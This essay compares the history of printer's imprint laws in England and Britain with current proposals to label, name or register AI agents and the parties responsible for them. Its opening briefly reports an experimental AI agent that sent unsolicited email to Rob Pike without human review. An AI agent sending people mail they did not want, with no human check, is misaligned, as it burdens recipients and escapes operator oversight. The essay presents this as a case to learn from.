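# What the history of printer's imprint laws suggests about requiring AI agents to identify who is responsible for them

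## What an imprint is and what identifying an AI agent would mean

A printer's imprint states who printed or published a piece of printed matter, usually with an address. For centuries governments required printers to include one, or required newspapers to name an author or a responsible editor, so that somebody would have to answer for what the public read. Legislators and researchers now propose similar duties for AI-generated content and for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as browsing, buying or posting, with little step-by-step direction. Some of these duties are already in force. The older laws lasted long enough to show how printers, publishers and officials behaved under them, and that experience is an imperfect guide to what the newer duties might achieve.

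### A handbill and an email

On 11 October 1908 the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), a militant British group campaigning for women's right to vote, gave out handbills to a crowd in Trafalgar Square, urging the public to join a demonstration at Parliament two days later. St Clement's Press printed several versions, including the London Museum's *Votes for Women, men and Women come to the House of Commons* (1908). In the version that ended up in court, the union asked men and women to "help the Suffragists to rush the House of Commons". The police arrested three of the union's leaders, Emmeline Pankhurst, Christabel Pankhurst and Flora Drummond, on a charge of conduct likely to provoke a breach of the peace.

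*Votes for Women* (1908), the union's weekly paper, reported that the prosecutor accused the three of circulating the handbill and causing others to circulate and publish it. The police had not needed an imprint to find them. Christabel Pankhurst had shown the bill to an inspector who called at the union's office five days before the demonstration, and her mother told the court that she had been at the office "to take full responsibility". Christabel Pankhurst explained that the inspector had seen a proof, and that her remark about making the word "rush" larger referred to an instruction to the printer. The printer had therefore handled the word that the police objected to, but was not in the dock.

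On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, received an email thanking him for his four decades of work in computing. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and a notice at the foot read "You are interacting with an AI system". Pike was furious. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) worked out what had happened from transcripts on the website of AI Village, an experiment run by the nonprofit Sage. Sage gives several agents their own email accounts and open-ended goals. The goal that day was to do random acts of kindness. One agent found Pike's address, wrote the email and sent it without a human reviewing it first.

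Anthropic makes Claude Opus 4.5 but had no part in the experiment. Willison nonetheless saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such mail, and he thought Sage had made a bad choice in crediting the emails to the model. The email made clear that a machine had written it and included the project's name and web address. But the most prominent name on it was the model's, and some of the anger went to Anthropic rather than to Sage, which had set the goal and run the agent. One of the project's creators eventually replied to Willison that the team had now told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

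### The people behind a page and the people behind an agent

An imprint can name several people: the printer, who runs the press; the publisher, who puts the work into circulation; the author; and, for a newspaper or magazine, the editor who decided to include the piece. In a small shop, one person might do all of these jobs. Each law specifies which of them the imprint must name. The choice matters because a printer has premises and machinery and is easier to find than an author, but the work usually expresses the author's views.

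British election law still works this way. The government's *Statutory guidance* describes an imprint as the details that show who is responsible for publishing campaign material. For printed matter, the statutory provision on *Election material* requires the name and address of the printer and of the promoter, meaning whoever arranges the publication. Wakefield Council's *Imprints on candidate election material*, a page for candidates in the May 2026 elections, also lists anyone else on whose behalf the material is published. A leaflet may therefore carry three correct names.

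An AI agent has a chain of people behind it too. The provider is the company that makes an AI model or agent service available. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs a particular agent. The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts. For Pike's email, Anthropic was the provider and Sage was the operator. Sage was also the nearest thing to a user, since nobody else had asked for it. Three different parties hold these roles when, say, a travel company builds a booking agent on another firm's model and a customer uses it to find a hotel. Any of the three could be the responsible party, the person or company that a court can hold accountable for what the agent did.

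Writers do not all define these roles in the same way. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for an entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users, such as Microsoft, which puts OpenAI's models into its own products. The term can cover a provider or an operator. The paper also describes two complications that printers did not face. When someone downloads a model and runs it on private hardware, no outside company oversees the agent. An agent may also start other agents to do parts of a task, and others have no reliable way to tell that it has done so.

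### Labelling, naming and keeping a record

The word "identify" covers three different duties in arguments about AI, and a law can impose any one of them without the others.

A labelling duty requires someone to disclose that a machine produced a piece of content or is at the other end of a conversation. The disclosure may be a visible label, which is a notice people can read or hear, like the one at the foot of Pike's email. It may instead be a machine-readable mark, which is a signal in the content or attached to it that software can detect, such as a watermark or signed metadata. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that fairly simple processing can remove or forge such signals. Neither form of disclosure has to name anybody. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a watermark ordinarily shows that content came from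 AI and holds no information about the particular system.

A naming duty lets every reader see who is responsible. A voter who picks a leaflet off the doormat can see who promoted and printed it without asking anyone's permission. The equivalent for Pike would have been an email that named Sage as its sender. An invented name defeats the purpose. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* describes an email that the AI researcher Cameron Berg received from "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The recipient can't tell from such a name who runs the agent. Printers similarly used false imprints, which name an invented, wrong or foreign printer or place.

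Under a record-keeping duty, the reader may see no name, but somebody holds a record that a court or an official can use to trace the responsible party. Usually the reader sees a code, and an official or private registry lists who answers for each code (or, in earlier times, each printing press). Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to look up that aircraft's incidents and maintenance. The AI equivalent is an agent identifier, a code or credential that an agent presents and that someone can link to its provider, operator or user. Who may have access to that information is a separate decision. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing a user's details only on request, to someone who has shown a compelling need or won approval from an independent adjudicator.

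Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, but not who is responsible for it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues observe that a person who receives this notice may still not know which AI system it is, and that both this person and an investigator may lack the information needed to pursue the matter if the system does harm, including the deployer's identity. The security expert Bruce Schneier published an example on his blog, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). The email's opening lines describe the sender as "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one", with instructions never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asks. They mention an operator but don't name one. The email clearly discloses that a machine is writing, but a recipient with a grievance would have nobody to take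 it to, and a court couldn't identify anyone either unless some company happened to have kept the right records.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes to narrow that gap by adding identifiers to existing disclosure duties. The recipient would then learn that a machine is writing and have an identifier to quote to an official.

### What the duties are for, and what they may cost

For most of their history, imprint laws have served to help punish unlawful content. This was the purpose of the British Act of 1799, which required a printer's name on almost everything printed. Identification can also help settle who should compensate whom. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Heather Flanagan (2026) imagines that her agent overspends on a trip, buys something she told it not to buy, or gives away confidential information. Before anyone can decide who should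 bear the loss, they have to know which parties took part and what authority each one had. Election imprints are meant to show voters who is campaigning, according to Wakefield Council. Identification may also deter people from acts they expect others to trace to them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that websites might let agents skip bot-screening tests in exchange for an ID, and then use the ID to track and discourage abuse.

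Identifying an AI agent also helps people stop it, since it may still be sending messages or moving money. This purpose hardly arises with a single handbill, which does nothing more once a reader has it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues give the example of a regulator who hears that an agent is running financial scams. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can match it to the agent's details and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

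These aims call for different duties. A voter deciding how much to trust a leaflet needs the name on the leaflet. A prosecutor or a victim needs only a record that is accurate and still exists when they ask for it. Someone trying to halt an agent needs to reach the operator or the provider quickly and may not care who the user is. Flanagan adds that a service can often verify that an agent has authority to do something without learning who granted it, and that some of the problems people raise may not require identifying the agent.

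The main objection to compulsory identification is that anonymity protects speakers from reprisal. A worker who writes about a dangerous factory, or a critic of the local police, may have good reason to stay anonymous even if they break no law. If the law demands a name, they can sign and take the risk, leave the name off and commit an offence, or keep quiet. The burden may fall hardest on law-abiding people, because someone who already means to publish something criminal adds little to their risk by omitting the imprint. Reprisals can come from the authorities as well as from private enemies. *Votes for Women* reported that police arrested two WSPU members for obstruction in Piccadilly eight days after the Trafalgar Square rally, as they handed out bills announcing a meeting in a concert hall.

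The strength of the objection depends on the duty. A label saying that a machine wrote something exposes nobody, while a name on the page exposes the speaker to everyone, including vindictive people. A record exposes the speaker to whoever keeps it or can get access to it, so the speaker's safety depends on the keeper being careful and on courts refusing unjustified requests. Chan, Kolt and colleagues note that a data breach could make such records public, and that anyone who obtains a user's identity can pass it on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

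Identifying who is behind an AI agent may reveal much more than authorship. Flanagan describes a person who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and allows for a job interview that must be kept from the person's employer. Anyone who can link that request to its user learns about the user's health, finances and plans. Chan, Ezell and colleagues fear that governments or deployers could use such information for surveillance, since what agents do may reveal nearly as much as what their users do.

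The strength of the old argument for anonymity depends largely on whose speech it is. If a user dictates a complaint and an agent posts it, naming the user unmasks an author, and the argument applies in full. But nobody at Sage chose to write to Rob Pike, so it is harder to see what speech would have been lost if the email had named Sage.

### Questions to put to every law

Comparing an English press law of the 1600s with an AI agent bill of 2026 requires asking the same three questions of both. The first is whom the law requires to be named. The complaints against Anthropic show that even an accurate name can mislead if it identifies the wrong party in the chain. The second is who checks the name, and whether they check before publication or only after something has gone wrong. The third is what the penalty is, and whether it falls on the writer or the owner of the press.

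It also matters how imprint laws worked in practice. Did officials catch people who wrote unlawful material, or printers who had forgotten to include an imprint? How did people evade the rule, and how much money or effort did that take? What lawful speech did the rule prevent?

That last question is the hardest to answer. Courts keep files on the people they convict, but nobody records the pamphlet that a nervous printer turned away or the message that a user decided not to send. The evidence therefore nearly always understates this harm.

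## England before 1695: named printers under a licensing system

English law required printers to name themselves long before the Act of 1799. In the seventeenth century, this duty was part of a licensing system under which an official had to approve a text before anyone could print it. The government also limited the number of presses and sent people to search them. These other controls make it hard to tell what the printer's name achieved by itself, though it achieved nothing in the best-documented prosecution of the period.

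### The rules of 1637 and 1662

On 11 July 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, issued a decree on printing. *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, by John Rushworth, reproduces its thirty-three articles. Article 8 required anyone who printed a book, ballad, chart, portrait "or any other thing or things whatsoever" to put on it their own name, the author's name and the name of the person who had ordered the printing. If they didn't, they would lose the copies, officers would wreck the press and type, and the court could add a fine, prison or corporal punishment.

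Other articles of the decree made it easy for officials to check whether the name on a title page belonged to a lawful press. The decree listed twenty master printers and allowed no others, apart from the king's printers and those at the universities. Each of the twenty had to give a bond of £300 and promise to print only licensed books. Carpenters had to notify the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, before building a press, and landlords had to do the same before letting a room to a printer. Anyone who set up an unauthorized press faced the pillory and a whipping through the City.

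Who licensed a book depended on its subject. Senior judges approved law books, the Secretaries of State approved history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London approved most other things, including poetry. The licenser received two manuscript copies and kept one so that nobody could change the text afterwards. His name and approval appeared at the front of the book. The printer also had to enter the book in the register of the Stationers' Company, which had only encouraged registration before the decree made it compulsory (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*). Officials and the guild therefore had their own records in addition to the names printed in the book.

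The decree lasted four years, until Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in July 1641 and the old controls on the press collapsed. That October the Company complained to the House of Lords that the operators of a secret press in Holborn had defied its searchers. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 1995) describes how Parliament and the Company rebuilt the system with a licensing ordinance in 1643, which only partly worked.

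After the monarchy returned, Parliament passed the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*. Section 6 kept the printer's duty in nearly the same words, but now required the printer to "declare the Name of the Author" only if the licenser asked for it. Readers of a lawful book might never learn who wrote it, even when an official knew.

Section 6 also banned forgery, but only of the names and marks of people who held the sole right to print a particular book, as a similar article had done in 1637. The ban served the book trade's monopolies. A printer who made up a publisher did not violate it, although he still broke the law by leaving out his own name.

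Some members of Parliament later forgot these rules. In December 1960 Christopher Chataway introduced a bill to relax the requirements of 1799 and told the Commons that printers had no legal obligation to include an imprint before the eighteenth century (Hansard, 1960). The following June, Lord Ebbisham dated the first obligation to the end of that century (Hansard, 1961). The 1637 decree and the 1662 Act show that both men were wrong. Deazley also lists rules from before and between those two. A proclamation by Henry VIII in 1546 required the names of the printer and author and the date of printing. Parliament required the author's name in January 1642, and the names of the author, printer and licenser in 1647. The long gap between the end of the 1662 Act and the Act of 1799 may explain the mistake. The gap also affects how we read the surviving books, since a printer who left his name off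 a pamphlet was breaking the law in 1665 but generally not in 1705.

### The raid on Cloth Fair

Under the 1637 decree, the heads of the Stationers' Company could search any house or shop at any hour, look at what was on the press and ask to see the licence. The decree also required master printers to hire journeymen who couldn't find work, whom it partly blamed for secret printing. Under the 1662 Act, the Company shared its power to search with the king's messengers, who carried warrants. Searching a nobleman's house required a special warrant (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*).

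In August 1663 Roger L'Estrange took over as Surveyor of the Press, the official in charge of suppressing unlicensed printing. He thought the guild was part of the problem. *John Twyn* (Keymer and Qiao, 2024) quotes him as saying that "The most Dangerous People of all are the Confederate Stationers". If he was right, the guild that kept the register also included the people most likely to evade it.

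John Twyn was a poor printer with a workshop in Cloth Fair, near Smithfield. L'Estrange's men had searched it before and had broken or taken away his press, and Twyn had promised to behave. In early October 1663 L'Estrange heard that a press there was running at night. The official account, *An Exact Narrative of the Trial and Condemnation of John Twin* (1664), records his court testimony about what followed. He employed someone to watch the house. At about four one morning he got word that the printers were "at it as hard as they could drive". He set out with a constable, a king's messenger and Thomas Mabb, a printer who could read type.

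L'Estrange's party heard the presses working and knocked for up to half an hour. Twyn's household opened the door only when L'Estrange sent for a smith to break it down. By then the apprentices had broken up most of the type, and someone had thrown the printed sheets down the back stairs. Mabb read the one corner of type that was still intact while another man compared it with a sheet, and the words matched. Many of the sheets were still wet. The party found about a thousand copies of part of *A Treatise of the Execution of Justice*, which argued that if a king had shed innocent blood, his people had a duty to put him to death.

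The Crown charged Twyn with treason under an old statute that required proof of intention, so the trial depended on whether he had known what he was printing. His apprentice, Joseph Walker, testified that Twyn had set some of the type himself and had returned proofs corrected in handwriting "not much unlike his hand". Several witnesses said he had called the text "mettlesome stuff". Twyn insisted that he had never read a line of it. Half of the jurors were booksellers and printers, who would have known how unlikely this was. The jury convicted him after about half an hour.

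The judges also wanted to know who wrote the book. Twyn said that the manuscript had come from the maid of Elizabeth Calvert, a radical bookseller, and that he didn't know the author. Lord Chief Justice Hyde told him that he could expect no mercy unless he named the man, but Twyn never did. Keymer and Qiao report that on the gallows, on 24 February 1664, he implied that he knew who it was. Historians still don't know who the author was. Calvert spent time in prison, but the Crown never prosecuted her over the *Treatise*, apparently because the Earl of Carlisle protected her. Twenty years later L'Estrange recalled that another printer had completed the work after Twyn's death.

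The imprint rule did not help catch Twyn. L'Estrange found him through a tip, a watcher and the noise of the presses, and the physical evidence was metal type and wet paper. The rule could not have worked on him anyway, because an honest imprint on that book would have been a confession to treason. The *Exact Narrative*, by contrast, has a model imprint, "Printed by Thomas Mabb for Henry Brome at the Gun in Ivy-lane". The government's side had no reason to hide, and Mabb had helped to convict Twyn.

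Two days after Twyn's trial, the same court tried the bookseller Thomas Brewster for publishing speeches attributed to the men who had condemned Charles I. The printer Thomas Creek looked through a copy in court and recognised his own type. "This is my Letter, and here I ended", he said, pointing to page 36. He believed that Simon Dover had printed the rest but couldn't swear to it. Because the job had been divided between workshops, neither printer could give evidence about the whole book.

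According to the preface of the *Exact Narrative*, more than three hundred different treasonous, seditious or scandalous works had appeared since the king's return in 1660. The writer wanted stricter control of the press and so had a motive to give a high figure. Even a much smaller number would mean that most printers of such works were not being caught.

### Blank pages, joke addresses and borrowed names

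The easiest way to evade the rule was to leave the name out. Some printers gave only initials. Keymer and Qiao think Twyn was probably the "J. T." who printed several books for the bookseller Andrew Crook, but they can't be certain.

Others used false imprints. In 1588 Puritan critics of the English bishops began to publish the Marprelate tracts, illegal satirical pamphlets written under the pen name Martin Marprelate. One carried the imprint "Printed oversea in Europe within two furlongs of a bouncing priest", which Chataway quoted to the Commons. This obviously false imprint hid the printer and mocked the clergy.

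A plausible foreign address was more useful, because it suggested that the people responsible were beyond the reach of local officials. From the 1660s onward, many books in French named their publisher as Pierre Marteau of Cologne, who never existed. Printers in different places could use his name, so a shared imprint did not show that two books came from the same printer. London printers also used false Cologne addresses. A review of Joseph Hone's *The Paper Chase* (2020) in the London Review of Books mentions Thomas Braddyll, whom the authorities arrested in about 1683 for helping to print an illegal tract with a false Cologne imprint. Parliament had let the 1662 Act lapse in 1679 and did not revive it until 1685, so it was not in force at the time. Braddyll and his associates hid their location because the content was dangerous, whether or not the law required a name.

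The Act expired for good in 1695, ending both licensing and the duty to name the printer. Deazley shows that the House of Commons refused to renew it for mostly commercial reasons. Its members complained about restraints on trade and about the Stationers' monopoly on classical authors, a grievance that the philosopher John Locke had pressed on his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. They also argued that the Act had failed in its purpose and that the ordinary courts could punish seditious writers, but they said little about free speech.

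Title pages after 1695 often carried a name, but seldom the printer's. According to the Grub Street Project, an online reference work on the London book trade, the fullest imprints named the printer, the bookseller who owned the copyright and the seller. Pamphlets commonly shortened this to "London: printed and sold by" a single person. This normally meant that the work had been printed in London and that the person named sold it, though a modern reader would take that person for the printer. Historians call such sellers trade publishers. They distributed pamphlets for others, did not own the copyright or employ the printer, and might not know who the author was.

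Unlike a false imprint, a trade publisher's imprint gave a real name and a real shop. The arrangement was closer to using a nominal signatory, someone named as responsible who did not control what was published. But a trade publisher did take part in the business, and the law treated anyone who offered a work for sale as having published it, so officials had someone to question. The owner and the author remained hidden, and checking the name in the imprint would have revealed nothing wrong.

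### Finding a printer without a name rule

After 1695 the government could still prosecute people for seditious libel, but it had to find them first. When an anonymous pamphlet, *The Memorial of the Church of England*, attacked the queen's ministers in July 1705, the authorities offered £200 for the author and £50 for the printer. The larger reward for the author fits Lord Chief Justice Scroggs's remark in 1680 that printers were easy to find and authors were hard, but that "one Author found, is better than twenty Printers found".

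The printer was David Edwards, who had learned secret printing as Braddyll's apprentice. He put no names on the title page and left out any ornaments that might be traced to his shop. He had survived several earlier raids, perhaps because the messengers who enforced the rules took bribes. Investigators still identified him by late August, and he eventually gave himself up. But he could have known little about his customers, according to the London Review of Books. A woman in a black mask had brought the manuscript, ordered 250 copies and left half a sheet of paper with a jagged edge. Edwards was to hand over copies only to a courier who had the other half. Hone thinks at least three people wrote the pamphlet, and their identities are still partly inferred. As with Twyn, officials could catch the printer and still be one or two steps away from the author.

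In *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* (1704), Defoe proposed a way to hold someone responsible without bringing back the licensers. He had recently stood in the pillory for a pamphlet of his own. He thought the only excuse anyone had ever offered for licensing was that authors were hard to find. He therefore suggested treating the last seller of a book as its author unless the book named a real author, printer or bookseller. He compared this to the laws on stolen goods and counterfeit money, which punished people for knowingly passing them on. Booksellers would then refuse unsigned books to protect themselves, and the government would not need to search workshops.

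Part of this is persuasive. A bookseller can see that a title page has no name on it without reading the book or judging whether it is seditious, so the rule would be easy to follow. In return, Defoe wanted authors who signed their books to have the exclusive right to print them. He was less thorough about false names, writing that anyone who used one should forfeit a sum but leaving the amount blank. And because any one of the three names would do, a trade publisher could have satisfied the rule and kept everyone else hidden. Defoe's own title page has only "London, Printed in the Year, 1704", so under his scheme whoever sold it would have counted as the author.

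Defoe's essay also describes harms of the old system. He wrote that licensers turned away sound works of divinity because they disliked the writer, so that "a Book was Damn'd for the Author". In his account, a licenser would find fault with almost any text until he was paid two or three guineas. Defoe was arguing a case and gives no count of the rejected books. But his complaint suggests that identification itself did harm, in addition to censorship, because an official who knows the author's name can punish the author by refusing the text. Beyond this, it is very hard to separate the harms of the name rule from those of licensing, because printers faced both together for most of the century.

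### One known book in four

Vogler, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Contrastive Attention Networks for Attribution of Early Modern Print* that printers left their names off about 25% of all known books and pamphlets, or tens of thousands of works, between the arrival of the printing press and the end of the eighteenth century. They attribute this to controversial content, censorship laws and piracy, among other reasons. Johndrow (2019) gives about the same share for Britain from 1473 to 1800 in *John Milton's Freedom of the Press Pamphlet Printers Found* and attributes it to fear of punishment.

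For much of those 327 years, a printer could leave his name off without breaking any general rule, so this figure doesn't show that a quarter of printers disobeyed the law. The 1637 decree and the 1662 Act were in force for a combined total of only about 31 years, though other orders add to that. A useful estimate of compliance would count only works from the years when a duty applied, and compare them with works from the years just before and after. Neither source breaks the figure down that way.

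The count also depends on which books survived and reached a library. Officials burned illegal pamphlets, and owners had reason to get rid of their copies, so unsigned works are probably missing from the total more often than signed ones. The 75% counted as signed also includes false and misleading names. The bibliographer David Foxon, whom the Grub Street Project quotes, observed that London books of the eighteenth century rarely gave the printer's name. That is hard to reconcile with an average of one unsigned book in four, unless the estimate treats a book as signed when it names only a bookseller or trade publisher.

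The estimate shows that unsigned printing was common and went on for centuries, but not how many printers would have signed their work without a law. Many probably would have, because a name on a well-made book was free advertising.

### Identifying printers by their damaged type

A printer who left out his name still left evidence on the page. Each letter was printed from a small piece of metal, which could bend or crack if dropped or pressed too hard and would then print a slightly deformed letter every time. If the same deformed letter appears in an unsigned pamphlet and in a book with a known printer, both probably came from the same shop. One match might be a coincidence or the result of uneven ink, so researchers look for many. Creek had relied on a similar skill when he recognised his own work in court. Statistical watermarks in AI-generated text also depend on patterns that readers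 don't notice, but developers add them deliberately.

The method's best-known result concerns *Areopagitica*, John Milton's argument against the licensing ordinance of 1643. It appeared on 23 November 1644 with Milton's name on the title page but no printer's. Johndrow reports that in 2019 a team at Carnegie Mellon University attributed the printing to Matthew Simmons and Thomas Paine of London, possibly with help from Gregory Dexter. Milton was willing to be known as an opponent of licensing, but his printers could go to prison for the pamphlet and evidently preferred to stay anonymous.

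In that study, software cut the letters out of the scanned pages, and people compared each damaged letter with all the others by eye, which was slow. Vogler and colleagues trained a neural network to narrow the search. The program first subtracts the average shape of a letter, leaving mostly the damage. It then compares two images at the same spots and calculates how different they are. The researchers had few confirmed matches to train it on, so they made artificial ones. They took pairs of undamaged letters from different books, gave both letters the same bend or crack, and varied the ink at random.

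They tested it on a secretly printed edition of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which scholars call the Ornaments edition. For letters that experts had already matched by hand, the program placed 56 to 58% of the correct matches among its five best candidates, compared with 40 to 41% for direct image comparison. In a second trial, the team searched for matches to 246 damaged letters from the book among more than half a million letters from 138 books by known printers. An expert then judged the top ten candidates for each letter without seeing the printers' names.

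The expert found at least one match for 80 of the 246 letters. Of the expert's confident matches, 31 pointed to John Richardson and 9 to John Darby, to whom an earlier scholar had attributed the book. One pointed to Robert Everingham, whom nobody suspects and who used different fonts. This supports a 2021 study that compared the type by hand and also attributed the book to Richardson. But the Everingham match suggests that even a confident judgement can be wrong, and the totals are not adjusted for how many books each printer contributed. The matches are good evidence for a historian, but a court should require stronger evidence before sentencing someone to death.

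The technique also needs signed books to compare against. Researchers could name Simmons, Paine and Richardson because those men had put their names on other, safer work. If a printer never signed anything, researchers can use damaged type to show that several pamphlets came from one shop, but not whose shop it was.

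## Britain, 1799 to 1961: a printer's name on almost everything

For about a century after licensing ended, the few British laws that required a printer's name concerned taxes and newspapers. *The Law Affecting Printers*, a legal handbook of the 1880s, describes a 1712 stamp duty that required the printer's name on every sheet to keep printers from escaping the tax. An Act of 1798 required every newspaper to carry the names and addresses of its printer and publisher. In July 1799 Parliament extended the requirement for a printer's name to nearly everything printed. Nobody had to approve a text before publication, so the 1799 Act shows more clearly than the laws of 1637 and 1662 what a printer's name could achieve without licensing.

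### From the handbill to the customer

William Pitt's government was at war with revolutionary France and feared an uprising at home. In March 1799, a secret committee of the Commons reported that France and British traitors were using sworn societies to overthrow the state (Prescott 2000, *The Unlawful Societies Act 1799*). Historians still dispute how serious the danger was. Francis Place, a former member of one of the societies, later wrote that the United Englishmen in London were a few hotheads egged on by government spies. But Place wanted to make his own society look respectable, and he knew little about the north of England.

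On 19 April Pitt told the Commons that every publication should carry the names of its author and publisher. The bill that appeared the next day required the printer's name and address instead. George Tierney, who led the opposition, thought the restrictions on printers were worse than requiring an official's permission to print, and predicted that the law would create an army of spies and informers.

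The Unlawful Societies Act gave officials several records to follow. Anyone who owned a press or a set of type had to register with the clerk of the peace, a county official, who passed the details to the Home Office. Type dealers had to keep a list of their buyers. Printers had to put their name, town and street on the front of a single-sided sheet, or on both the first and last leaves of anything longer. They also had to keep one copy of each paid job for six months, write the customer's name and address on it, and show it to any magistrate who asked.

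A magistrate could therefore use the imprint to trace a handbill to the printer's shop, and the kept copy to trace it from the shop to the customer. Readers learned only the printer's name. The customer's name stayed in the printer's files unless a magistrate demanded it, so the Act required printers both to name themselves and to keep records. The kept copy gave officials another way to trace a text if a printer refused to talk, as John Twyn had. But it was much cheaper to hide the customer than the printer. A printer who kept no record of his customer owed £20 for the whole job, while one who left off his own name owed £20 for every copy.

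Anyone who handed out a paper without the required imprint also faced the Act's £20 penalty for each copy, and any passer-by could seize the distributor and take them to a constable or magistrate.

### Twenty pounds a copy

A private person could prosecute an offence as a "common informer" and keep half the penalty, with the other half going to the Crown. Enforcement therefore attracted people who could make money from other people's mistakes.

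In March 1811 the printers, booksellers and publishers of the United Kingdom petitioned the Commons for relief. In the petition, which Hansard reproduces, they said that a printer usually printed between 250 and 5,000 copies of a handbill. At a penalty of £20 a copy, he would owe £5,000 for 250 unsigned copies. For 5,000 copies he would owe £100,000, of which the informer could claim £50,000.

A single magistrate decided the case without a jury. If he found against the printer, he could not reduce the penalty, and the printer could not appeal to the quarter sessions, the higher county court. An informer who lost did not have to pay the printer's costs. After winning a case over one copy, an informer could bring a new case over another, and the petitioners reported that some printers had faced several prosecutions over the same publication. The law was more lenient with newspapers, counting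 a whole print run as one offence.

### The title pages, the missing word and the bakers

Henry Martin, the MP who presented the petition, described three cases to the Commons on 19 March, according to Hansard. In the largest, some people knew that many copies of an edition of Cicero by the Elzevirs, a famous Dutch family of printers, had lost their title pages, and they asked several printers for replacements. A modern printer's name would have made the pages useless by showing that they were not original. One careful printer added his name anyway, but the others did not, and the penalties came to more than £100,000. A witness admitted that he had ordered the pages so that he could report the printers. The magistrate had no legal power to be lenient, and Martin said that he had broken the law himself to protect the accused.

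Another printer had produced a thousand copies of a notice for a new military book. He gave his name and "Paternoster-row", a well-known London street, but forgot the word "London". He had to go to the Guildhall and explain why he should not pay £20,000.

The third case came from Southampton, where the magistrates regulated the price of bread. The bakers calculated that a new price would lose them 1s 3d on every sack of flour, and they ordered a thousand copies of an appeal to the townspeople. The printer, Cunningham, was away in Portsmouth, and his shop rushed the job without meeting all the Act's requirements. He too owed £20,000. The magistrate who convicted him could only promise to write to the Home Secretary. Martin understood that the government had since let Cunningham off, but the Crown could perhaps forgive only its own half of the penalty. Martin feared that the informer could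 still sue for the other £10,000, and that a printer who couldn't pay would "rot in gaol the remainder of his days".

The Southampton case comes closest to showing harm to free expression. The bakers publicly criticised a decision by local magistrates, and a magistrate then convicted their printer. Martin did not suggest that this was revenge, and the magistrate seems to have tried to help. But when people can easily break a rule by accident, their enemies can use it against them. According to Hansard, Thomas Duncombe told the Commons in 1846 that people with a grudge against a Hull bookseller had used another clause of the same Act in this way, reporting him over a lecture in an unlicensed room. The bookseller was unable to overturn his conviction.

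Martin was arguing for the printers and had reason to choose striking cases, but other members gave examples from their own affairs. Henry Smith thought that three-quarters of the House might be liable, since many of them gave their tenants printed rent receipts. Spencer Perceval, the prime minister and Chancellor of the Exchequer, had called the Act "perfectly easy to be understood". William Smith replied that someone had just handed him a paper issued by Perceval himself that seemed to break it.

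### Did the prosecutions reach anyone dangerous?

The petitioners claimed that "in every instance of prosecution" the printed matter had been "of an innocent or even useful nature". They were an interested party and gave no list of cases. As established tradesmen, they might not have heard about the prosecution of a secret press, and they had no reason to mention one.

The printers may have exaggerated their claim, but ministers had good reason to produce a counterexample and produced none in the debates of March and April 1811. Martin also challenged the Attorney General to name a prosecution that had failed because nobody could find the printer, and he named none in Hansard's account of the debate on 5 April.

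Even if the claim was true, the imprint might still have been useful. If a printer put his name on a seditious pamphlet, the Crown could use the imprint to find him and charge him with seditious libel. The count of prosecutions for missing imprints would include neither those cases nor the pamphlets that printers refused because they did not want their names on them. To measure these effects, Parliament would have needed to know how many libel trials began because an imprint identified the printer, and neither side offered a figure.

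The petitioners' better argument was that a prosecutor must already have found out who a printer is to convict him of leaving out his name. If the content is unlawful, the prosecutor can then charge him for the content. The imprint offence therefore adds most when the content is lawful or a charge over it would be hard to prove.

The petitioners also pointed out that printers were most likely to forget the imprint on harmless work, such as a notice about stolen property that had to be out within a few hours. Printers of dangerous material had the law in mind. Informers had no reason to prefer the dangerous work, because they earned the same share of the £20 penalty either way, and a tradesman with a known shop was easier to find and more able to pay than someone with a hidden press.

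### The bargain of 1811

Martin proposed a single £20 penalty for each publication, however many copies the printer had made. The Attorney General objected that this would deter nobody who wanted to circulate "a mischievous paper". Perceval agreed that it would not prevent secret circulation and would affect only people who had made honest mistakes. He wanted to let magistrates choose how many penalties to impose, up to one per copy.

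Sir Samuel Romilly, a lawyer and criminal law reformer, replied that this would let one magistrate impose £20,000, more than any court would impose after a jury had convicted someone of libel. He also thought large penalties reached the wrong people. The law "bore particularly hard upon the honest and unwary", who did not try to conceal anything, while a real criminal might be hard to catch and unable to pay. Even the Masters in Chancery, senior court officials, had issued printed warrants without a printer's name, and Parliament had passed an Act to excuse them.

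Perceval was right that £20 was a trivial risk for a determined conspirator. But Romilly's point about detection weakens the case for a huge penalty, which would frighten careful printers much more than secret ones. If officials caught one secret printer in a hundred, a £20,000 penalty would cost such printers an average of £200 each, assuming they could pay at all. An informer would almost certainly notice a known tradesman who left out a word, so that tradesman could expect to owe nearly the full £20,000.

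The two sides settled on a limit of 25 penalties per publication. Magistrates could reduce each penalty to £5, and printers could appeal to the quarter sessions. For 5,000 unsigned handbills, the maximum fell from £100,000 to £500, or to £125 if the magistrate reduced all 25 penalties to £5. The informer's half fell from £50,000 to between £62 10s and £250.

Because of the limit, a printer who had made 25 unsigned copies could make another 4,975 without increasing the maximum penalty. Lawmakers who set a fine for each unlabelled message from an AI agent face the same problem, because an agent can send thousands of messages as easily as a few. One configuration error could ruin a small firm if the total fine had no limit, but a large spammer could treat a low maximum as a business expense.

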